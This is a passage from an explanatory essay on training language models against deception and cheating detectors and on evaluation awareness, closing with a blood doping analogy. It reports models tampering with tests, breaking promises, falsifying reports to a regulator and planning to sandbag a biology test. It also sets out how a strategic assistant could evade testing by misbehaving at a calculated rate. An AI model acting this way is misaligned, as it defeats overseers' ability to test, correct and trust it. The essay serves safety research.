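where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell toward zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 90%, the setting mattered much less.

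A short calculation shows why β can have such a sharp effect. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of an undetected lie against a truthful answer would become

new odds = old odds × e^((2 − 1)/β)

Suppose the starting model tells one undetected lie for every 1,000 truthful answers. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of such a lie by about 22,000, so lies make up 96% of these answers. With β = 0.2 the share is 13%, and with β = 0.5 it is 0.7%. In real training, the shift towards lying may occur at different values of β, because the reward model makes mistakes and training usually stops early.

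The penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, so it favors honesty only if that model is honest. Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, and a less honest starting model might have given worse results. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models now use ever lower values of β, which would weaken this protection.

Training against a detector could work better or worse on larger models. The detector became more accurate as model size rose from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Full training runs at 1, 3 and 8 billion weights showed no clear trend with size. All the results come from one dataset, and the detector learned from the same kind of examples it later labeled, which is an easier task than most developers would face.

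### Random mistakes are safer than predictable ones

If models turn deceptive by finding a pattern in the detector's mistakes, a detector whose mistakes have no pattern should work better. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could cheat by tampering with the tests. They simulated imperfect detectors by flipping some of the correct labels at random.

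With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The models' behavior followed these averages, as expected from the formula 2 − 3q when errors are random. The researchers then used two realistic detectors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) and a larger language model acting as a judge. Before training, these were at least as accurate as some of the simulated detectors, but they were no better, and often worse, at preventing cheating. Most models trained against them still learned to cheat.

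Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which judge would work best. Four judges were about equally accurate on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once a model trained against them.

Wong and colleagues also varied what happened after a detector flagged an answer. Small penalties didn't stop the cheating. Larger ones worked better, but they made evasion more likely, and under the harshest setting 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. When the detector was a probe, dropping flagged answers from training kept the model from shifting its activations to escape detection. But this didn't stop the kinds of cheating the probe had missed from the start, and it didn't help when the detector was a judge.

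Training on easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a detector, every model trained on hard problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of those trained on an easier mix. Honest attempts earn more reward when the model can often solve the problem, so cheating has less of an advantage. In a separate task, writing short biographies, a single judge did not reduce invented facts. Combining a more capable judge, a more sensitive threshold and an easier dataset reduced the rate by 86 percentage points compared with no detector.

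### Updating the detector during training

Another option is to keep refitting the detector as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes refitted after every update. Training adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the probe's score, which gives the training process much more information about the probe than an ordinary reward does.

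After training against fixed probes, the probes registered no harmfulness, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Refitting the probes on the same labeled examples made them harder to evade, because they followed changes in how the model represented harmfulness. Training against refitted probes did improve behavior. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little loss of general ability.

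This is encouraging because some researchers had expected refitting to be especially harmful. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) suggested that refitting might produce models whose internal states no probe could read. He suggested that a developer who trained against a fixed probe, by contrast, could probably still train a new one. In the experiment, new probes still separated honest from dishonest examples almost perfectly after training with refitted probes.

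The main check of the new probes used prepared examples, so it doesn't show that a probe would catch the trained model's own remaining lies. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its score on the same 100 honesty questions, which probably makes the improvement look a little larger than it is. In the harmfulness experiments, the models almost never refused outright but often changed the subject or produced garbled text, so a low harmfulness score didn't always mean a good answer.

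### Keeping the test for the end

A developer can also leave a detector out of training and use it only to accept or reject the finished model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an example from the researcher Matt MacDermott of how much this can matter. A team has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. The team's test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to evade, because a small change to a misaligned model's weights would make it pass.

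Suppose the team discards every model that fails and tries another idea. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass as well. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned) = (10/90) × (90/10) = 1

If the team instead penalizes failing the test during training, MacDermott expects a passing model to have only about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without a test, because training would turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. The 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the 10% is MacDermott's judgment. The example doesn't determine how training would change the models, and the penalty might make some models aligned that would otherwise have been misaligned.

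In the formula, such a benefit would have to outweigh the weakening of the test. Training on the test makes misaligned models more likely to pass, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned before they are tested. Suppose that share rises from 10% to 30%, all the aligned models pass, and half of the misaligned ones pass too. A passing model would then have a 46% chance of being aligned, nearly as good as when the test is kept out of training. The team would need to train only 1.5 models on average to get a pass, instead of 5.6. A developer might well prefer that if each training run is very expensive.

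### Does discarding failures work in practice?

MacDermott's calculation assumes that each new idea has an independent chance of success, but ideas from the same research field may succeed or fail together, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A pass on the first attempt would still mean a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass after one failure would mean only 10%. A team that kept trying until something passed would end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as if it had not tested at all.

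The truth is probably between these extremes. Even if alignment is fairly easy, some ideas will fail, and a test can help find them. But developers should treat each failure as evidence about their whole approach as well as about one model, and after several failures they should be less confident in the next model that passes.

A second worry is that far fewer than 10% of models may be aligned to begin with. If only 1% are, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. Using several tests could make up for this if their mistakes were independent, because each pass would multiply the odds of alignment. Passing three such tests, each as good as the one in MacDermott's example, would raise a 1% chance to 88%.

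Independent tests may be hard to find, however. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge, its accuracy on cheating answers fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34%. These judges were all language models with the same instructions, so a different kind of test might have lost less accuracy. But keeping a test out of training is evidently not enough if it misses the same things as the detector used in training.

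Developers who redesign the training after each failure and reuse the same test gradually fit their choices to that test, even though no model trains on it. Defenders of this approach reply that picking among a few dozen designs optimizes against the test much less than millions of weight updates would, and that machine-learning researchers regularly reuse validation data with only mild overfitting. That seems right for a handful of attempts. It is less reassuring when an automated system can propose and test thousands of designs, and it would then be sensible to keep a second test for the final decision.

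### The dispute over training on proxies

A detector's score is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the behavior developers want. Some researchers think developers should never train on certain proxies. Their main worry is that such training also selects for misbehavior the proxy misses. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a 2022 warning about this from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on tools that examine how a model reaches its answers "the most forbidden technique", because developers would lose their means of noticing misbehavior just when they need it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because this also rewards bad behavior that looks good.

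Research on monitoring a model's written reasoning gives these worries some support. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that light training against such a monitor helped, but heavy training led models to hide their intent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can also make the reasoning less informative.

Nanda replies that all training uses proxies, including the usual training on outputs, and that only experiments can show which ones are safe. A model's internal state might also reveal things that its outputs don't, such as whether it behaved well only because it recognized that it was in training. Nanda argues that training tends to produce whatever behavior earns the reward most easily. A detector therefore has to withstand a great deal of pressure if misbehavior is the only way to do well, but if an honest alternative is available,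 it only has to make misbehavior harder than that alternative.

The experiments fit this argument fairly well. Misbehavior fell when easier programming problems made honest work more rewarding, and when a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model made evasion less so. So to judge whether training against a detector is safe, a developer needs some idea of how attractive the honest alternative is, as well as how accurate the detector is.

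*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively concludes that developers should train on strong, varied proxies and hold some others back. Ideally, the easiest way around one detector would trigger another. The essay also recommends that when a detector catches misbehavior, developers work out which general principle the answer broke and train the model to follow it, rather than just penalizing the answer. This might also cover versions of the misbehavior that the detector would have missed, though the essay offers no direct test.

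#### What has to be held out?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a reliable held-out test would remain. Bronson Schoen, in a comment on Nanda's post, points out that developers who train on outputs can still check the model's reasoning or its internal state. If they train on the internal state and the bad behavior disappears, they have nothing more basic to check, and the model may only have become harder to read. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehavior, when the companies should have to prove that it doesn't.

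Nanda answers that a model's internal state can be tested in many ways. A model that defeats one kind of probe may not defeat another kind, or a probe for a different concept. The refitted-probe experiment supports this, but the shared decline of the four judges is a reason not to assume it.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* quotes a rule from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that both sides could perhaps accept. Developers may train on any proxy, as long as they keep some measures uncorrelated with it for validation. This rule is better than a ban on one type of tool because it addresses the reason for the ban, but it is harder to follow, since developers seldom know how closely two detectors' mistakes are related. They could find out by training a model with a known flaw against one detector, then measuring how well the others still catch the remaining misbehavior.

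Developers also have to make sure that a held-out test stays out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily train on something they meant to reserve, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them. Such accidents don't always cause measurable damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that after a similar mistake at OpenAI, the company's measure of how well monitors could use the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant.

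## Can recognizing a test become the trigger?

Keeping a test out of training does little good if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may behave well whenever a situation looks like a test and misbehave elsewhere. The trigger that survives red-teaming is then the absence of a test, which a red team can only fake because everything it does is a test.

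### How red-teaming could favor this trigger

Test inputs often share a style. One of Anthropic's suites consisted of many variants of three stories, in which the model could blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. If developers enforce good behavior only on such inputs, part of what the model learns may apply only to those inputs.

The arithmetic used earlier for chats and coding tasks shows how. Let z = a + t on inputs in the red team's style and z = a on all others, where a is the model's general tendency to misbehave and t is an adjustment tied to the style. Penalizing misbehavior on the red team's inputs lowers a and t equally, because both affect z there in the same way. Suppose both start at 0, so the model misbehaves half the time everywhere. Once training lowers z to −5 on the red team's inputs, a is −2.5, and the model misbehaves on 0.7% of those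 inputs and 7.6% of the others. If a second round in the same style lowers z to −8, the rates fall to 0.03% and 1.8%.

Misbehavior in real use falls in both rounds, so this is not an argument against red-teaming. But the model misbehaves 11 times as often outside the tests as in them after the first round, and 54 times as often after the second, so the test result becomes a worse guide to real use. If some other reward favors the misbehavior in ordinary use, a stays high and most of the drop in misbehavior during tests has to come from t.

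Selection can produce this pattern in things that don't reason. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from artificial evolution. Researchers wanted digital organisms that did not replicate too quickly, so they checked replication rates during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

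Language models show signs of something similar. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic withheld its full results on the three stories because Haiku often remarked that it was being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done. The company assumed that Haiku also recognized the test in many cases without saying so, and did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, and recognizing the tests may explain part of that good record.

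### Recognizing a test, reacting to it and protecting a goal

A model can recognize a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles, which allow the model to point out that it may be in a test but say it should act as if the consequences could be real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance".

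A model can also react to a test without any plan, as in the arithmetic above, where the style of the input changes the probability of misbehaving. And a model could behave well in tests to protect a goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change it. All three models may get the same good score, but only the first model's score is a fair guide to real use.

An exchange with Claude 3.7, reproduced by Kovařík and colleagues, shows how hard it is to infer a model's motive. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of ethical behavior and answered correctly. Recognizing the test apparently changed what it did, but we can't tell from its reasoning whether it cared about passing, being deployed or doing what the testers wanted.

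Each possibility needs different evidence. Researchers can look for signs in the model's words or activations that it recognizes the test. To find out whether the model reacts to that recognition, they have to change what it believes about the test while keeping the task the same. Motive is harder to identify, because a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else will act alike as long as approval is useful.

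### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured the reaction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the study mentioned earlier of successive versions of o3, none of which had received safety training.

Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may take the statement for a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbook pages. These described what the grader and another party preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

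They trained two copies of each version. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some feature f and the other party its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the other party prefers it)

The conflict matters because if the documents described only the grader, a model that wanted to please users might conclude that users liked f too, and its behavior would look like obedience to the grader.

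The first features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The average gap in the grader's favor grew over four successive versions of o3, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed relatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

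A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. To finish a coding task, the model had to use a tool it had just promised a supervisor not to use. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
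|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. The late version already broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table before it read any documents. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

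The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes several checks of its method. The researchers trained three models, each to please a particular party, and the method usually identified the right one, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap for Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15 points.

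A model that follows its grader behaves well wherever it expects a reward for doing so. If a red team penalizes its lies, the model may learn only to recognize where lies are penalized, which would hide the lying instead of removing it.

But the experiment changed what the model believed the grader wanted, not whether it believed a grader was present, so it doesn't show that any version of o3 behaved worse when it thought nobody was checking. The evidence for an increase comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model could simply mean that the model had not adopted the beliefs. Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately leaves motive open.

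### Making a model blind to the test

If a model can't tell a test from real use, it can't behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro writes the limit as

Δ ≤ B × √(2I)

where Δ is the difference in average harm between tests and use, B is the greatest harm a single answer can do, and I is the information that the model has about which setting it is in. On this scale, complete certainty about an even choice is about 0.69. Setting B to 1, so that Δ is a difference in failure rates, an I of only 0.02 still allows a difference of 20 percentage points. A developer would have to remove well over 97% of the information before the formula promised much.

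Santos-Grueiro tried to remove it through training. A small classifier reads the activations in the model's last layer and guesses which setting the input came from. The model trains alongside it to lower

task error − λ × classifier's error

so it is rewarded for doing its task and for making the classifier guess wrong. The number λ sets the pressure. When the classifier is right only half the time, the setting is no longer easy to read at that point in the model.

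The experiments used simple stand-ins for test recognition. One model agreed with a false claim when the user was a flat-earther but not when the user was a scientist. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and a third revealed a memorized secret in "debug mode". Santos-Grueiro raised the pressure gradually from 0 to 1.

| Behavior | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
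| Agreeing with the false claim | Stops only near 1.0 | Stops near 0.4, then returns |
| Writing insecure code | Never stops | Stops between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returns |
| Revealing the secret | Stops near 0.83 | Stops between about 0.44 and 0.63, returns, then stops again |

The clearest success was the Qwen model's secret, where the behavior stopped as the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. With the false claim, the classifier's accuracy was already at chance at a pressure of about 0.5, but the model kept agreeing with the flat-earther until the pressure had roughly doubled. A developer who relied on the classifier would have concluded too early that the model could no longer recognize the trigger.

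Santos-Grueiro suggests that in Llama, information about the setting moved to other parts of the model and restored the behavior from there. That is possible, but we can see only that the behavior returned, and the classifier's readings don't establish where the information went. For the insecure code, the paper describes those readings as near chance in one place and not in another. Each result also comes from a single fixed prompt, so "stops" means only that the answer to that prompt changed.

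To use the method against real test recognition, a developer would not need to know which cues give a test away, but would need many labeled examples of tests and of real use. Some differences between tests and real use should also affect a model's answers. If a model ignored everything that distinguishes a real hospital from a fictional one, it would miss information relevant to its answer as well as signs of a test.

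### How often do current models recognize tests?

Anthropic now measures test recognition in its models' activations as well as in their words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

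The share of transcripts with any recognition could be higher than 43%, since lower scores include recognition that affected nothing. The figure also depends on the judge's opinion that a choice was connected to the recognition. It doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The main complaint from cheema is that, without this information, the system card gives developers' customers and outside researchers almost no basis for adjusting their confidence in the audit.

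Counting only what models say aloud gives much lower numbers. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, breaks the audit down by turn of the conversation:

| Awareness of a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In activations only | 6.5% |
| In words only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model voiced its suspicion in 1.1% of turns, but clear signs of it appeared in 7.6%. Someone reading only the text would have missed about six in seven of those turns.

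The internal measure also misses cases. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, but the measure clearly registered awareness in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all turns). If it missed the same proportion of silent cases, the model would have suspected a test in roughly 25% of turns. That estimate is fragile because it depends on a very small share of turns, and spoken and silent suspicion may leave different traces. But it supports the caveat in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

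In the o3 study, two versions of the model mentioned a grader in about 30 to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to draw this out, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor that found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Counts of explicit mentions could become less reliable as models gain control over what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the company's best at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

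#### Does recognition change behavior?

The most direct recent evidence on a released model comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which reports a few days' work. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-use version of Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in a programming environment built to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

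This looks like a large reaction to the test. The added line might also have worked as a reminder that conduct mattered, which an honest employee might heed too. The results come from only one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. Across the whole set of tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited a flaw in an ordinary benchmark task, and peralice's impression was that it lied and took advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The low score on the tempting environments may therefore overstate how much the model had improved.

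Reducing recognition, the reverse experiment, would show more directly how a model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. Anthropic has tried this on Mythos Preview by inhibiting the activations associated with evaluation awareness. Højmark and colleagues report that pushing Claude Fable 5's activations away from its representation of its grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. Other researchers have rewritten benchmark prompts to look more like real use, and Santos-Grueiro reports that models' behavior shifted systematically. However, cheema found little or no estimate of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

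### Testing a model that may be strategic

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to show the stakes. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never writes insecure code in a test. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at random 1% of the time, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. An assistant that passes therefore has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

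That reassuring number depends on the assistant behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. If a misaligned assistant would recognize every test and write secure code during it, it would always pass, so the chance that the company's assistant is misaligned would stay at 50% no matter how many tests the company added.

Partial recognition falls in between. If the assistant recognizes half of the tests and keeps its 1% rate on the rest, 500 informative tests remain, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.7%. If it recognizes 99% of them, only ten informative tests remain, and a pass only lowers the chance to about 47%.

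Blinding the assistant helps a great deal, but a strategic assistant can adapt to that as well. Suppose it can't tell tests from use and wants to write insecure code as often as possible after release. If it does so with probability p each time, it can expect

10,000 × p × (1 − p)^1,000

successes. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes the tests about 37% of the time and, if it passes, writes insecure code about ten times. That is an average of fewer than four successes, compared with 10,000 for an assistant that recognizes every test. Hiding the test works much as unannounced sampling does in sport, by making every occasion risky. Ten vulnerabilities could still be too many if one is enough for a disaster.

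Kovařík and colleagues don't claim that the models they discuss already reason this way consistently. They argue that anyone who uses tests to argue that a model is safe should state what they assume about its ability to recognize those tests. Their analysis also applies to systems that only act as if they were strategic, such as the diesel cars whose software switched to low emissions during official tests.

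### Innocent reasons for suspicion

A model may suspect a test simply because the situation is implausible. Real employees rarely leave proof of an affair in the inbox of an AI that is about to be shut down, and a capable model should notice that. The suite given to Haiku 4.5 repeated three exotic stories in many similar variants, which is enough for a model to recognize a test even if it has no interest in deceiving the testers. Santos-Grueiro cites work that used simple classifiers on models' activations to show that many existing safety benchmarks look distinctly like tests, and other work in which recognition increased predictably with model size. On this view, models are becoming more aware of tests mostly because they are getting better at reading.

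That seems right as an account of recognition, but it doesn't make the test results more reliable. A model that innocently treats a scenario as fiction may play a villain in the test and behave well in real use, in which case the test overstates the danger. It may also behave better than usual in the test because the moral of the story is obvious. Developers can't assume that these errors cancel out, so they need to measure whether the test overstates or understates the danger for each model.

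More realistic tests would help whether the cause is innocent or strategic, but they are hard to make. In a study by Needham and colleagues, models could still tell tests from real use with accuracy well above chance after the researchers removed the explicit signs of a test.

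## How did athletes respond to tests for particular substances?

Athletes always know when they are being tested, because officials ask for a sample, whereas a model has to work it out. Athletes and their doctors can also learn roughly what laboratories look for. Blood doping means artificially raising the number of red blood cells, and athletes have a long record of changing how they do it after new tests appear.

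### A drug that resembled a natural hormone

Red blood cells carry oxygen to the muscles, and endurance performance depends largely on that supply. Erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone made mainly by the kidneys, causes the bone marrow to make more red cells. The kidneys release more of it when oxygen runs low. In the 1980s doctors began using manufactured EPO to treat anemia in people with kidney disease, and athletes soon adopted it.

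Before EPO, athletes who wanted more red cells used transfusions. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) banned these after the 1984 Olympics, although no test for them existed (Krumm, Saugy and colleagues, *Indirect biomarkers of blood doping*). EPO offered a similar benefit without collecting and storing blood. Laboratories in the 1990s could not distinguish injected EPO from the body's own, so athletes could take large amounts without fear of detection (Lewis, Mørkeberg and colleagues, *American College of Sports Medicine Expert Consensus Statement*, 2025). In the late 1990s, runners broke the men's 5,000-meter and 10,000-meter world records several times within two years. The timing suggests that EPO may have contributed, but the records alone don't show who doped.

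### A limit that riders could approach

Cycling's governing body, the International Cycling Union (UCI), could not detect the drug, so in 1997 it began measuring the drug's effect on hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that consists of red cells. Men with a hematocrit above 50% and women above 47% had to stop racing for 15 days. Officials took blood without warning on the morning of a race, analyzed it in a nearby hotel and had the results in about an hour. Zorzoli's *Blood Monitoring in Anti-Doping Setting*, the UCI's own account, describes the program as a way to protect riders' health, make races fairer and decide whom to test for drugs.

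The limit was the same for all men, so those with a lower natural hematocrit had more room to dope. A man who started at 42% could raise his level by 8 points and still race, while one who started at 48% could add only 2. Some people, including residents of high altitudes, exceed such limits naturally, and Zorzoli recommends certificates that allow them to compete. Lewis and colleagues also report a suggestion that the limits encouraged some athletes to aim for them. A rider just under 50% passed, whether his level was natural or the result of careful doping.

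Hematocrit is also a proportion, so it falls when an athlete dilutes the blood with extra fluid, even if the number of red cells stays the same. A German and Austrian investigation that became public in 2019 found athletes using this masking method along with transfusions.

The UCI later added other measurements, including reticulocytes, which are newly made red cells. Their share of all red cells rises while EPO is stimulating the bone marrow. Once the body has more red cells than it needs, the marrow slows production and the share falls. A high level of hemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, together with few reticulocytes therefore suggests that an athlete used EPO earlier or had a transfusion. In 2004 the UCI set a limit on an index that combines the two:

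index = H − 60√R

Here H is hemoglobin in grams per liter and R is the percentage of reticulocytes. The limit for men was 133. A man with H = 165 and R = 0.25 would pass the separate limits for hemoglobin (at most 170) and reticulocytes (at least 0.2%, added in 2005), but his index would be 165 − 60 × 0.5 = 135, which is over the limit. The combined limit was harder to meet than either separate limit, but it was still the same for every man.

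### The EPO test and the return to transfusions

For the 2000 Olympics in Sydney, the IOC approved a blood screening test, followed by a urine test that could identify manufactured EPO directly. The urine test separates molecules by electric charge, which differs slightly between natural and manufactured EPO. From mid-2003, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accepted the urine test on its own.

The main weakness of the urine test was that EPO leaves the body within days, while red cells live for about 100 to 120 days. An athlete can therefore still benefit from the extra cells on race day, when no trace of the drug remains. The test is also slow and expensive, so laboratories run it only on the samples for which anti-doping organizations order it.

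Zorzoli describes three ways cyclists responded to the EPO test. Some took smaller amounts of EPO, which the test could detect for a shorter time. Some stopped using it well before a competition, and others went back to transfusions. Microdosing, which means taking small, frequent doses, later became a common way to keep red cell counts high with less risk of a positive test.

At first athletes could use a donor's blood for the transfusions. In 2004 laboratories introduced a test that detects donor blood by finding red cells whose surface markers differ from the athlete's own. One American cyclist who failed the test blamed a twin who had supposedly died before birth and left him with a second type of blood cell. In later samples the second type gradually disappeared, as it would after a transfusion.

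Athletes then turned to storing and reinfusing their own blood, which contains no foreign cells. In 2006, Spanish police seized hundreds of frozen blood bags and detailed transfusion calendars in an investigation called Operación Puerto. Laboratories still have no direct test for transfusions of an athlete's own blood, more than 20 years after the test for donor blood was introduced.

The order of events fits the idea that athletes switched methods to avoid the tests, and the seized calendars and later confessions make it more convincing. But transfusions required more equipment and help than injections, and mistakes in storing blood or matching blood groups could kill. So even when the EPO test didn't stop athletes from blood doping, it made doping harder for some of them and exposed them to new dangers.

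### What cycling's averages can prove

Average hematocrit and hemoglobin among the cyclists that the UCI tested fell steadily after 1997, then rose again in 2003 and 2004. The averages stayed within the normal range for professional endurance athletes.

The fall is consistent with riders reducing their doping to stay under the limit. But the UCI had no comparable group of riders without a limit, and some of the fall could be due to dilution. The rise is also ambiguous, because the average would go up by half a point whether one rider in ten raised their hematocrit by 5 points or every rider's rose by half a point for some harmless reason.

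Extreme reticulocyte values are more informative. The table gives the share of samples in each range.

| Reticulocytes | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Below 0.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Below 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Between the first two years and the last two, high values became about 80% rarer and low values about four times as common. The share of samples outside the range of 0.4 to 2.5% almost doubled, from 5% to 10%, but officials who looked only for high values would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The increase doesn't mean that doping doubled, because low values may last longer than high ones and so turn up in more samples.

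Zorzoli argues that altitude can't produce such low values, and that any illness severe enough to do so would prevent a cyclist from racing. The riders, procedures and equipment had not changed. Zorzoli concludes that a limited number of riders had changed how they doped, also citing rumors and similar suspicions in other sports. The figures are for samples rather than riders, so a few riders who were tested repeatedly could account for many of the low values. The low values are good evidence that doping methods changed, but weaker evidence that the EPO test caused the change.

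One rider's record shows how a series of tests can reveal more than a single test. At the start of a stage race in July 2002, the rider's reticulocytes were at 2.3%, so officials ordered a urine test for EPO, which was negative. Hematocrit usually falls by about 3 points during such a race, but this rider's rose, and reticulocytes dropped to 0.28%. Several more urine tests were negative before one was positive, almost a year later. Zorzoli chose this example because the suspicion proved correct, so it doesn't show how often such suspicions are wrong. At that time, the UCI used abnormal profiles to select riders for drug tests and did not treat them as proof of doping. That changed with the Athlete Biological Passport.

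### A steroid that nobody was looking for

Athletes who used EPO after 2000 had to avoid a test they knew about, but no laboratory was testing for the steroid tetrahydrogestrinone (THG) when several sprinters used it in the early 2000s. THG was nicknamed "the Clear", and the sprinters got it from BALCO, a Californian company that gave its name to the scandal that followed.

Laboratories screened urine for the chemical signatures of known steroids and could detect even obscure ones. In 2002 Catlin and colleagues found norbolethone in an athlete's sample. No company had ever sold this steroid, but researchers had recorded its signature during clinical trials in the 1960s, as *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* recounts. THG was a new compound, so laboratories had no signature to compare it with.

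In 2003 a track coach sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe. A laboratory in Los Angeles identified the steroid in it, THG, and developed a urine test that officials could also use on stored samples. Until then, officials could not tell from the lack of positive tests how many athletes were taking THG.

Researchers also tested THG on modified yeast cells and confirmed that it strongly activates the androgen receptor, the protein through which testosterone acts. This kind of test detects a substance's effect rather than a known structure, so it could flag a steroid that nobody has described. That is useful because chemists could produce an almost limitless number of variants. But natural testosterone activates the same receptor, so a positive result doesn't prove doping. Researchers later found THG in a urine sample by combining the yeast test with a chemical analysis.

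### Positive tests and actual doping

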